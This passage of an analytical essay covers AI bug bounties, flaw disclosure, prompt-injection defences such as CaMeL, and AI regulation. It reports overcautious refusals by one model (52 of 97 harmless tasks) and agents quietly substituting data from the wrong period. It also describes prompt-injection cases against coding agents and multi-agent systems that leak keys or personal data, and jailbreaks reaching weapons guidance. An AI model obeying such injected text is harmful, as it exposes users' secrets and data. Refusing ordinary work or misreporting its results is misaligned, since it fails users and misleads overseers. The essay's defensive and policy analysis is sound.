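OpenAI moved partly towards this on 25 March 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty beside its existing security programme. OpenAI (2026) says it accepts reports about risks of abuse and harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The table below shows how OpenAI's published rules would treat several problems.

| Reported problem | Bounty programme | CVE number |
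|---|---|---|
| A user can open data beyond their permissions | Security | Generally only if the flaw is in software that OpenAI distributes |
| A stranger's text reliably hijacks a user's agent and leaks the user's data | Safety | Not settled by the published rules |
| A model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning | Safety | Not settled by the published rules |
| A jailbreak produces rude language | Neither | No |
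| A model states a falsehood | Neither, unless it leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy | No |

It is surprising to find the hijacked agent under safety, because EchoLeak worked in much the same way and Microsoft gave it a CVE number. By Lin and colleagues' criterion of intent, any such attack is a security matter. OpenAI seems to separate the programmes by permission, since a hijacked agent uses access that its user really has, whereas a security flaw gives someone access they shouldn't have. Lundgren and Möller's definition would not support that division, because in both cases the attacker gets access that is inappropriate relative to the user.

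The proprietary information is even harder to explain as a safety matter, because its loss mainly hurts OpenAI. OpenAI says its two teams may pass reports to each other "depending on scope and ownership". Ownership presumably means which team is responsible, so a report's label may partly reflect how OpenAI has organised its staff. The label matters less to researchers who report to Google. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google combined its rewards for abuse and security into one table, and one panel pays the highest reward for which a report qualifies.

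OpenAI requires attacks that hijack an agent to work at least 50% of the time. This spares its staff from investigating flukes, but a hijack that works one time in ten is useful to a criminal who can try it on many people. The rule may be less rigid in practice. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an online post that criticises the threshold, quotes programme rules that allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show they are not flukes.

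OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding can now earn a base payment of $100,000, and more with bonuses. When the post appeared, the safety programme had paid for six findings, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but adds that outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects.

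Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for particular dangers. One offered $25,000, more than three times the safety programme's maximum reward, for a single jailbreak that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions about biological risks. OpenAI pays for the jailbreaks it most wants to know about, so it must have some reason for excluding ordinary ones other than that all jailbreaks are trivial or that paying for them is impractical.

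### Three coding agents without a CVE number

A company may accept a report of a fault and pay for it without ever warning the public. Programmers use the website GitHub to share code and propose changes to each other's projects. A project's maintainers can have an AI agent read each proposal automatically. In October 2025 a security engineer, Aonan Guan, reported to Anthropic that text in a proposal's title could make the company's agent run commands and post secret access keys in a comment. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then got similar results with agents from Google and GitHub.

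*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub $500. None of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, a notice that tells customers about a flaw. Guan said he knew some users were still running a vulnerable version and might never find out. Scanners don't flag the problem without a CVE number, and security teams have nothing to track without an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

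The vendors didn't answer Lyons's questions, but their actions suggest a defence. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted proposals. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. A CVE entry is most useful when a later version fixes a defect in an earlier one. If every version of an agent can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, a CVE entry may give customers little information that isn't in the manual. Guan himself told SecurityWeek that the injected text "is not a bug", because the agent is designed to process such text.

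mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) takes this reasoning further. It argues that calling such a flaw "fixed" after blocking one hostile prompt gives customers a false sense of safety. They would be better off knowing how much power they have given an agent that an attacker might take over.

If that is right, companies have a reason to tell customers more. Customers have to work around a flaw that no update can remove, and they can't do so if they don't know about it. There is also still a case for a CVE number. Anthropic blocked one of the agent's tools and Google added protective instructions, so older versions were easier to attack than newer ones. Guan doubted that either change solved the underlying problem, but customers still had a reason to update.

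Practice has changed somewhat since then. In August 2026 the security company Novee presented further flaws in coding agents at the Black Hat conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a prompt injection that let attackers run code and steal keys. Google rated its own flaw 10 out of 10 and changed how its agent decides what to trust. OpenAI tightened security in its own project and documented the risky file. Anthropic's flaw resembled the one Guan had reported, so the different treatment probably reflects a change in how such reports are handled more than a difference between the kinds of flaw.

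The change is uneven. Guan had sent Anthropic another report in April 2026, about a hole in a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had already found and patched the hole, so it closed the report as a duplicate. In The Register's *Even Claude agrees*, Guan accepts that timeline but complains that customers got neither an advisory nor a CVE number. Anthropic has since hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure.

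### One list for every kind of flaw

Companies could avoid some of these disputes by not asking whether a fault is a security flaw. The AI Vulnerability Database comes close to this. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database sorts its entries into security, ethics and performance. One entry from 2025 describes a model that rates the mood of short texts. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changes with the country named, such as India or Iraq. No attacker is involved, and the database files the problem under ethics. A clinic choosing a model could look up biases like this one and security holes in the same place.

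However, the domains are not much easier to separate than security and safety. Krawczyk and colleagues describe privacy as part of ethics, but the database's own chart puts privacy and physical safety under performance, and the theft of training data under security. The database has also stayed small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, none from 2024. A broad definition doesn't help customers if few people contribute. Customers also can't work out what to do about an entry from its domain, whereas a CVE entry often lets them do so by naming the affected version.

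In 2025 Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues called for a system in which outsiders could report "flaws" in general-purpose AI. Piao, Li and Woods summarise the group's demands as standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Related work on "coordinated flaw disclosure" covers bias and misuse as well as security. A researcher can report a "flaw" without first having to prove that it counts as a "vulnerability".

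The relay would especially help the clinic's patients. A patient who gets a false answer about two medicines knows only the clinic and can't tell which developer supplied the model. The clinic may not have a disclosure policy. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes a similar problem among professionals. When its researchers reported flaws that involved both AI and other software, vendors almost always replied, in effect, that the flaws were not their problem. The vendors considered themselves responsible for the model but treated prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as out of scope.

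If a company accepts reports of every kind of flaw, somebody has to read them all. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty programme for open-source software until the end of the year. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid. A programme that paid for reports of hallucinations would probably attract far more submissions. Even leading models make so many factual errors that anyone could collect hundreds of examples in an afternoon, and the developer would learn almost nothing from them.

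That is a good argument against paying for each example, but a weaker one against a form that offers no payment, where patients can report dangerous answers. The form would still need staff, but they could look for patterns instead of answering every claim for money.

### A separate route for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks fall between these cases, because most are trivial and a few are extremely dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, focus mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

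OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that concern weapons, but participants have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. A researcher outside these programmes may be breaking the developer's usage rules just by testing, and a safe harbour for security research may not cover faults that the security policy excludes.

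Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest two stages of reform. Developers would first narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks, keep reporting channels open all year, and share data with each other. Later, an independent body would receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer, and allow publication after a fixed period. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI directly into CERT/CC's process. Handling these reports will require a way to deal with faults that don't violate any security policy, since CERT/CC defines vulnerabilities by such violations.

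The proposal depends on developers being able to act on a report. Google says that problems such as jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If Google is closer to the truth, a fix would often not be ready by the end of the agreed delay before publication, and publication might then help people who want to build weapons. The independent body would still be useful for grading jailbreaks and telling governments about them, but published reports would have to stay very general.

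Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two Anthropic programmes. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires an application and confidentiality. The one for cyberattacks lets anyone report a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model without a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had shut down access to the model over an alleged cyber jailbreak days after its launch. Instructions for a biological weapon may be more dangerous to publish, which would justify keeping them secret, but it is hard to see why this would justify silence about a jailbreak's existence after Anthropic has fixed it.

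### Whether the sorting follows a real difference

The sorting does follow some real differences. An engineer can often find the line of code that lets one customer open another's files, change it and test the result. A tendency to invent facts is spread across a model's parameters, and reducing it may require new training. OpenAI's test for whether a flaw gets a CVE number also matches a familiar security concept, the CIA triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

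But much of the sorting has other causes. Between 2018 and 2025, 46 of the vendors in the Edinburgh study made 205 changes to what their policies said about AI. One of them, Nubank, described reports about its language model applications as "temporarily" out of scope. Some of these changes probably came from learning, but the nature of a fault does not depend on how many staff a company has to deal with it.

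Companies seem readiest to act when the victim is a customer or the company itself, and the loss is easy to trace to their product. Model extraction, which takes the developer's property, is in scope in nine of ten policies. Improper access to data, much of which belongs to customers, is in scope in every policy that mentions it. Jailbreaks, which mostly endanger outsiders, are in scope in three of eleven. A pharmacist deceived by a forger, for example, has no account with the developer and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. This difference in treatment partly reflects the available evidence, but it also reflects who is in a position to complain, which is a poor guide to who deserves protection.

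Companies also use one label to decide whether to pay for a report, how urgently to repair the fault and whom to warn, though these questions need separate answers. It makes sense to pay for information that is valuable and hard to find, which rules out most hallucinations. The urgency of a repair should depend on how much harm the fault can do, and a warning should go to whoever can act on it. A patient who discovers that a clinic's chatbot is wrong about two medicines has no claim to a bounty, and no scanner will look for the error. The clinic still needs to know right away, because other patients may be asking the same question.

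## Arguments for and against designing security and ethical safeguards together

The clinic has to decide who plans its chatbot's safeguards long before anyone reports a flaw. It could leave access limits to its technician and patient care to its nurses, with separate budgets and tests. Or they could plan everything together and check how each change affects both attackers and ordinary patients. Researchers who have compared safety with security mostly favour some form of joint planning, but the arguments for keeping the work separate are stronger than that agreement suggests.

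### The case for joint design

Refusal training is an ethical safeguard, since it exists to stop a chatbot from helping people do harm. It works only as long as those people can't get round it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that determined users won't give up when a model refuses a plain harmful request. A developer who wants to prevent harm therefore has to defend the refusals against attack, which is a security task. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety.

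In a dispute about jailbreaks, critics said that the bomb-making advice people coaxed out of chatbots was too crude to matter. Qi and colleagues answer that a chatbot's refusal is worth defending in its own right, because bypassing it will cause more harm as models improve, and defenders need the practice.

A safeguard that an adversary can remove can still protect people. Most of the clinic's patients will never try to remove it. Someone who asks, half joking, how to change the date on a prescription gets a refusal and probably drops the idea. Qi and colleagues themselves recommend assessing safeguards separately for accidental and deliberate harm, because some that fail against attackers still prevent accidents. For example, the hidden mark that some companies add to AI-made pictures helps honest people recognise those pictures, although a forger can often strip it out. The argument for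 joint design is therefore strongest where a single determined person can do great damage after removing the safeguard, and weaker where most of the harm comes from carelessness.

Another reason for joint design is that one flaw can make both accidents and attacks possible. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save work now and cause trouble later, such as leaving experimental code in a finished product. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and found 31 kinds of technical debt in AI systems, which they connected to six safety concerns and twelve security concerns. They connected nine of the 13 kinds that affect safety to security as well.

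The studies reported unreliable data most often, in 27 of the 60. The clinic could easily have this problem if its chatbot drew its answers from a shared folder of leaflets and nobody checked what went into it. A receptionist might save an out-of-date leaflet there by mistake, or a disgruntled former employee might replace a leaflet with one that gives a dangerous dose. The patient would read the wrong dose either way, and the clinic could prevent both by having a pharmacist approve every change.

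The count of nine shared kinds out of 13 probably overstates the overlap. Tukur and colleagues list attacks with doctored inputs as a safety concern, and bias and poor explanations as security concerns. Without those three entries, five shared kinds remain. The links also show what a shortcut could cause, but not how often it does. Even a partial overlap matters, though, because if one team checks the leaflets for mistakes and another checks them for tampering, they will do much of the work twice, or each will assume the other has done it.

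The third argument is that fixing a problem on one side can cause harm on the other. Qi and colleagues report that adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to withstand them, can lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the developer of the clinic's rash classifier used it, patients would find it harder to get an early appointment by retouching a photograph, but the classifier might miss more dangerous rashes in unaltered photographs. A security team that tested only for retouching would count the training as a success even if this happened.

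One could reply that this calls for a shared decision more than a shared design. Two teams could work separately and exchange results, provided somebody had the authority to weigh missed rashes against queue-jumping. That seems right for a large company, but the distinction hardly matters in a small clinic with only one technician.

### The case for separate design

The clearest argument for designing security and ethical safeguards separately is that their methods differ, as in Lin and colleagues' example of Alice sending a message to Bob. A forger, Eve, can compute the checksum, CRC(m), for any message m because the formula is public. She can't compute the message authentication code, MAC(m, k), without the secret key k. A longer or more complex checksum wouldn't help because it still wouldn't use a secret key.

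Machine learning has a similar contrast. Let L(θ, x, y) measure how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an input x whose right answer is y. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average error small:

min_θ E[L(θ, x, y)].

Here E means the average over typical inputs. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker will add the most damaging change δ that is no larger than ε, and makes the error small even then:

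min_θ E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y)].

An accident that happens once in a million uses hardly affects the average but, as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls its trigger can make it happen every time. Estimating accident rates requires a lot of representative data, whereas testing a defence may require only one attack that works. The two tasks take different skills, and few people have both.

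Different tools don't have to come from different designers, though. An authentication code detects noise as well as tampering, because a garbled message won't match it. An engineer who had thought about both noise and Eve might install one code where two separate teams would install two. But an authentication code only tells Bob that something is wrong. If the line is noisy, Alice also needs an error-correcting code so that Bob can repair the message, and somebody has to make the two codes work together. The example supports having specialists who talk to each other.

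The measures differ as well. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models whose parameters are public, on behalf of MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They used 264 prompts covering eleven hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Each model received the prompts in plain form and then again after the testers had altered them with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap:

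resilience gap = safe answers without attack − safe answers under attack.

Maple and colleagues treat safety without an attack and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. To see why, suppose one chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of plain prompts and 10% of altered ones, while another gives them to 15% and 20%. Judged only by the gap between its two rates, 5 points rather than 8, the second chatbot looks more robust, but it gives more unsafe answers with or without an attacker.

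Such a measure is also easy to misread. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The software that judged the answers could have made mistakes too.

These are good reasons to report two numbers, but the tests behind them should share the same prompts, judges and grading, because otherwise the scores can't be compared. A measure of what the system can do is also necessary. Maple and colleagues recommend reading both scores alongside one, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". If the clinic had one team for harmful answers and another for jailbreaks, each could improve its score by making the chatbot refuse more often, and nobody would be responsible for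 the patients who got no help.

Another worry is that one broad remit will weaken work on both goals. Lin and colleagues warn that unclear terms can scatter research effort and lead to ill-fitting policies. Qi and colleagues give some evidence that attention to one goal can displace attention to the other. In a 2023 report on one of Meta's Llama models, the word "safety" appears 299 times, while "security" appears five times and never in connection with attacks on AI. Conversely, a team that cares only about strong defences may reject a cheap measure that would prevent many accidents because a skilled attacker could bypass it.

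The history of medical devices is better evidence than a word count of whether combining safety and security dilutes either goal. American manufacturers already had to manage the safety risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 telling them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. A general duty to be safe apparently hadn't led enough manufacturers to think about attackers. The remedy was to give the same manufacturers a second, explicit duty rather than make someone else responsible for security. This suggests that naming both goals and checking both can prevent dilution. Lin and colleagues, who insist on the distinction between safety and security, also recommend designing for both from the start.

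Secrecy is another reason to keep some of the work separate. Qi and colleagues report that when American officials considered helping other countries protect nuclear weapons, they often found safety technology easier to share than security methods, which could reveal weaknesses in their own systems. Similarly, clinics could freely warn each other about a chatbot's medication errors, but would want to fix a security flaw before describing it. This affects what a joint team may publish, but needn't affect who belongs to it.

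Finally, people disagree about ethics in ways that they may not disagree about security. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values vary between people and change over time, so they don't give AI developers one fixed target. Even removing bias involves contested choices. In one well-known project, researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a model's representation of words but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. But nobody at the clinic thinks that strangers should read patients' records. If the clinic put bias and security into one plan, an argument about stereotypes could delay a security fix.

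But an ethical requirement can be settled while a technical one is disputed. Everyone at the clinic agrees that the chatbot shouldn't call a fatal combination of medicines safe, which is an ethical requirement, but they may well disagree about whether receptionists should read patients' conversations, which is a question about access. The clinic would do better to separate rules by whether they are disputed, enforcing the settled ones immediately and taking the others to a panel of patients and staff. Großmann considers a similar proposal, that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process, and replies that this only moves the problem to deciding what makes a process fair. That is a serious difficulty for a company with a billion users, but an imperfect process is probably good enough for a clinic whose patients can come to a meeting.

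### Two designs for the clinic's chatbot

The clinic could let the chatbot read everything and use all its tools, relying mainly on the developer's training to make it refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions in documents. Alternatively, the clinic could use the system's architecture to limit what the chatbot can do, so that a deceived model couldn't do much damage.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a prominent example of the architectural approach. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Suppose a patient uploads a specialist's letter and asks the chatbot to send a summary to the nurse. The system would work like this:

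1. A "privileged" model sees the patient's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: open the letter, have it summarised, send the summary to the nurse.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the letter and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't open records or send messages.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the clinic's rules before each use of a tool.

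If the letter contains a hidden instruction to retrieve other patients' records, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the program has no step that opens those records. The instruction could still corrupt the summary. The clinic's rules might stop the software from sending the summary to an outsider, but they couldn't verify its accuracy.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while the agents did about as well at their tasks as without it. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tried five models, each on 949 tasks that contained an attack. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

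The remaining attacks all succeeded because agents passed data to each other mixed with instructions. In one demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of information about job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address as well. The agent that read the database treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions and emailed the information to the outside address. The team was vulnerable even though each agent was secure by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues then built a version in which agents pass data to each other separately from instructions, and none of the attacks succeeded.

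The 12.9% average combines very different results across models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and 0% against GPT-5.5. So training alone protects much better than it used to. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 0% result, because attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model in a larger test.

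On 112 workplace tasks without any attacks, CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The version with separate channels lowered it by about three more points. Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to write its whole program before seeing any data. If a letter revealed that the patient also needed a blood test, an ordinary chatbot could book one, but a CaMeL system could do so only if the program had allowed for it.

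Some failures were more worrying than an unfinished task. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested period, it sometimes supplied data for a nearby period, and the program kept running because the model that wrote it never saw the substitution. At the clinic, a nurse might receive last year's kidney results labelled as this month's. A measure against attackers would then have produced false medical information with no attacker present, and joint testing should catch this kind of damage.

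Training can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised the setting as a test of prompt injection and became cautious, so the rate might be much lower in a real clinic. But whatever the cause, refusing a patient's question about an appointment leaves the patient without an answer.

*INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer by typing commands, found less benefit from architecture. Neither a simplified control based on CaMeL nor Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured it. Among the added defences, only extra training of the model gave a measurable improvement. *INFUSE* didn't use the full CaMeL system and limits its conclusions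 to its own adaptations, so its results don't refute CaMeL. They do suggest that the protection depends on building the whole separation carefully, which a small clinic would struggle to do without a supplier's help.

A narrower chatbot might suit the clinic better. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably secure with current language models, but they think an agent with one job can be. One of their examples is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from the official leaflets. The model finds the relevant passages, and the software shows them to the patient word for word. The chatbot can't invent a claim that two medicines are safe together, but a user's prompt can still lead it to leave out a passage, such as a warning about who shouldn't take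 the drug. It also can't adapt its explanation to a patient who doesn't understand the leaflet.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also note that even telling a patient to see a doctor could be a problem for such a chatbot, because it would be medical advice that isn't in the leaflet. Avoiding such advice may protect the company that supplies the chatbot, but a patient who describes chest pain needs it, so the clinic would have to provide a separate way to reach a person.

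The table compares what each approach does about the harms that the clinic worries about.

| Harm | Relying on training | CaMeL | Quoting leaflets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged letter makes the chatbot open other patients' records | Less likely | Blocked, if the separation is complete | Blocked, if it has no access to records |
| A forged letter distorts a summary | Less likely | Still possible | Doesn't arise, as it reads no letters |
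| A visitor gets instructions for forging a prescription | Less likely | Still possible | Blocked |
| The chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe together | Less likely if training rewards "I don't know" | Still possible | Blocked, but it may omit a warning |
| Receptionists read private conversations | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| One ethnic group gets slower replies | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

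CaMeL does little about jailbreaks because it treats the user's request as trusted. It is designed to stop somebody else's text from taking control of the chatbot, but a visitor who wants to forge a prescription is entitled to give the chatbot instructions. Training is the main protection against such requests, unless the clinic limits the chatbot to a job so narrow that it can't discuss forgery. The last two rows concern the clinic's own conduct, and no safeguard inside the chatbot will address them unless someone at the clinic decides they matter.

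Architecture can nevertheless enforce some ethical rules. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks its rules each time the system uses a tool, so it can easily forbid an action but can't naturally require that something eventually happen. Their example is a rule that a security team's software must resolve or pass on every incident before it finishes. The clinic could want a similar rule that the chatbot must alert a nurse before the conversation ends if a patient reports chest pain. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a simplified map of everything it might do and checks the map against such rules before any step runs. If a possible path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the program back to the model for repair.

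The same check could cover a rule against opening a stranger's record and a rule about reaching a nurse, which is good evidence that joint design can save effort. But the simplified map can lead the software to reject some safe programs, and a check on the program can't tell whether the model recognised "a tightness when I climb the stairs" as chest pain. The technician can therefore guarantee the alert only for symptoms the model identifies, and the nurses know better than the technician which descriptions it is likely to miss.

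On this evidence, the clinic should use both approaches, but for different risks. Limits on tools and records protect better against what the chatbot might do, because the technician can verify them without predicting every attack. Training and narrow sources, such as leaflets, matter more for what it might say. The nurses should help choose the limits, since patients will be the ones affected if any are too strict.

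### The EU AI Act

European lawmakers addressed both accidental faults and deliberate attacks in one article of the EU AI Act. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medicine, policing and hiring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers errors and faults, including those that arise when a system interacts with people. It also covers attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and names data poisoning and adversarial examples.

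Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but it doesn't set a design standard. The ban applies only where the exploitation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include illness, although some illnesses amount to disabilities. A clinic that used its chatbot to press patients with dementia into buying unnecessary and harmful treatments could break this rule. A clinic that carelessly let a swindler use its chatbot this way probably wouldn't, because Article 15 addresses that kind of failure.

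Article 5's ban on exploiting vulnerable people has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 15's duty to make high-risk systems accurate and secure was due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then both backed new dates of December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

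The delay matters more for accuracy and for tampering with advice than for patients' records, which European data protection law already requires the clinic to keep secure. Even after the delay, Article 15 would apply to the clinic's chatbot only if it counted as high-risk. A chatbot that only booked appointments probably wouldn't, while one that advised patients on treatment might count as a medical device.

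Article 9, on managing the risks of high-risk systems, contains the clearest instruction to design security and ethical safeguards together. It requires developers to consider how the Act's requirements affect each other, and whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A developer who used adversarial training on the rash classifier would therefore have to consider how the training affected accuracy for different groups of people. Article 9 is subject to the same delay as Article 15.

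This arrangement answers part of the case for separation, because the Act firmly bans what lawmakers could agree to ban and leaves developers to balance the requirements that depend on the system. It connects the ban and the requirements less well, because nothing in Article 5 makes a company responsible when a stranger exploits vulnerable people through its insecure product, a harm that joint design is supposed to prevent.

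### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute, with a narrower remit. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

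The official reasoning, which was close to the argument about dilution, was that an institute with limited staff should work on the gravest dangers and that protecting citizens from them is a government's main job. The timing suggests that politics also played a part, since the announcement came days after the UK and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, which called for AI to be inclusive as well as safe. The argument from disagreement may have mattered too, because a new government can more easily keep its predecessor's work on biological weapons than its views on bias.

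Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut attention to bias. His worry has some force, because an algorithm that wrongly denies benefits to many disabled people may do more harm than a clumsy fraud, though no criminal is involved. The government could reply that equality and data protection regulators still had powers over such systems. But those regulators deal mostly with the organisations that use AI, and they probably had less access to new models before release than the government's AI Security Institute.

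The institute's later work didn't strictly separate security from safety. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. That is a safety problem by Lin and colleagues' criterion, since it needs no attacker. In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered both the strength of safeguards against misuse and the use of chatbots for emotional support, which concerns people's dependence on AI. The institute's work in these areas largely stayed the same, as Kyle had said it would.

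The institute kept accidents and attacks together under the name of security, and the government removed one part of ethics, fairness, from its priorities. The technical reasons for separating security from ethics have little to do with fairness. Testers who already compare a model's responses to plain and altered prompts could use much the same equipment to compare its answers to patients of different ethnic groups. The government may have had good reasons to give this work to someone else, but it would then have needed to say who, and to give them similar access to the models.
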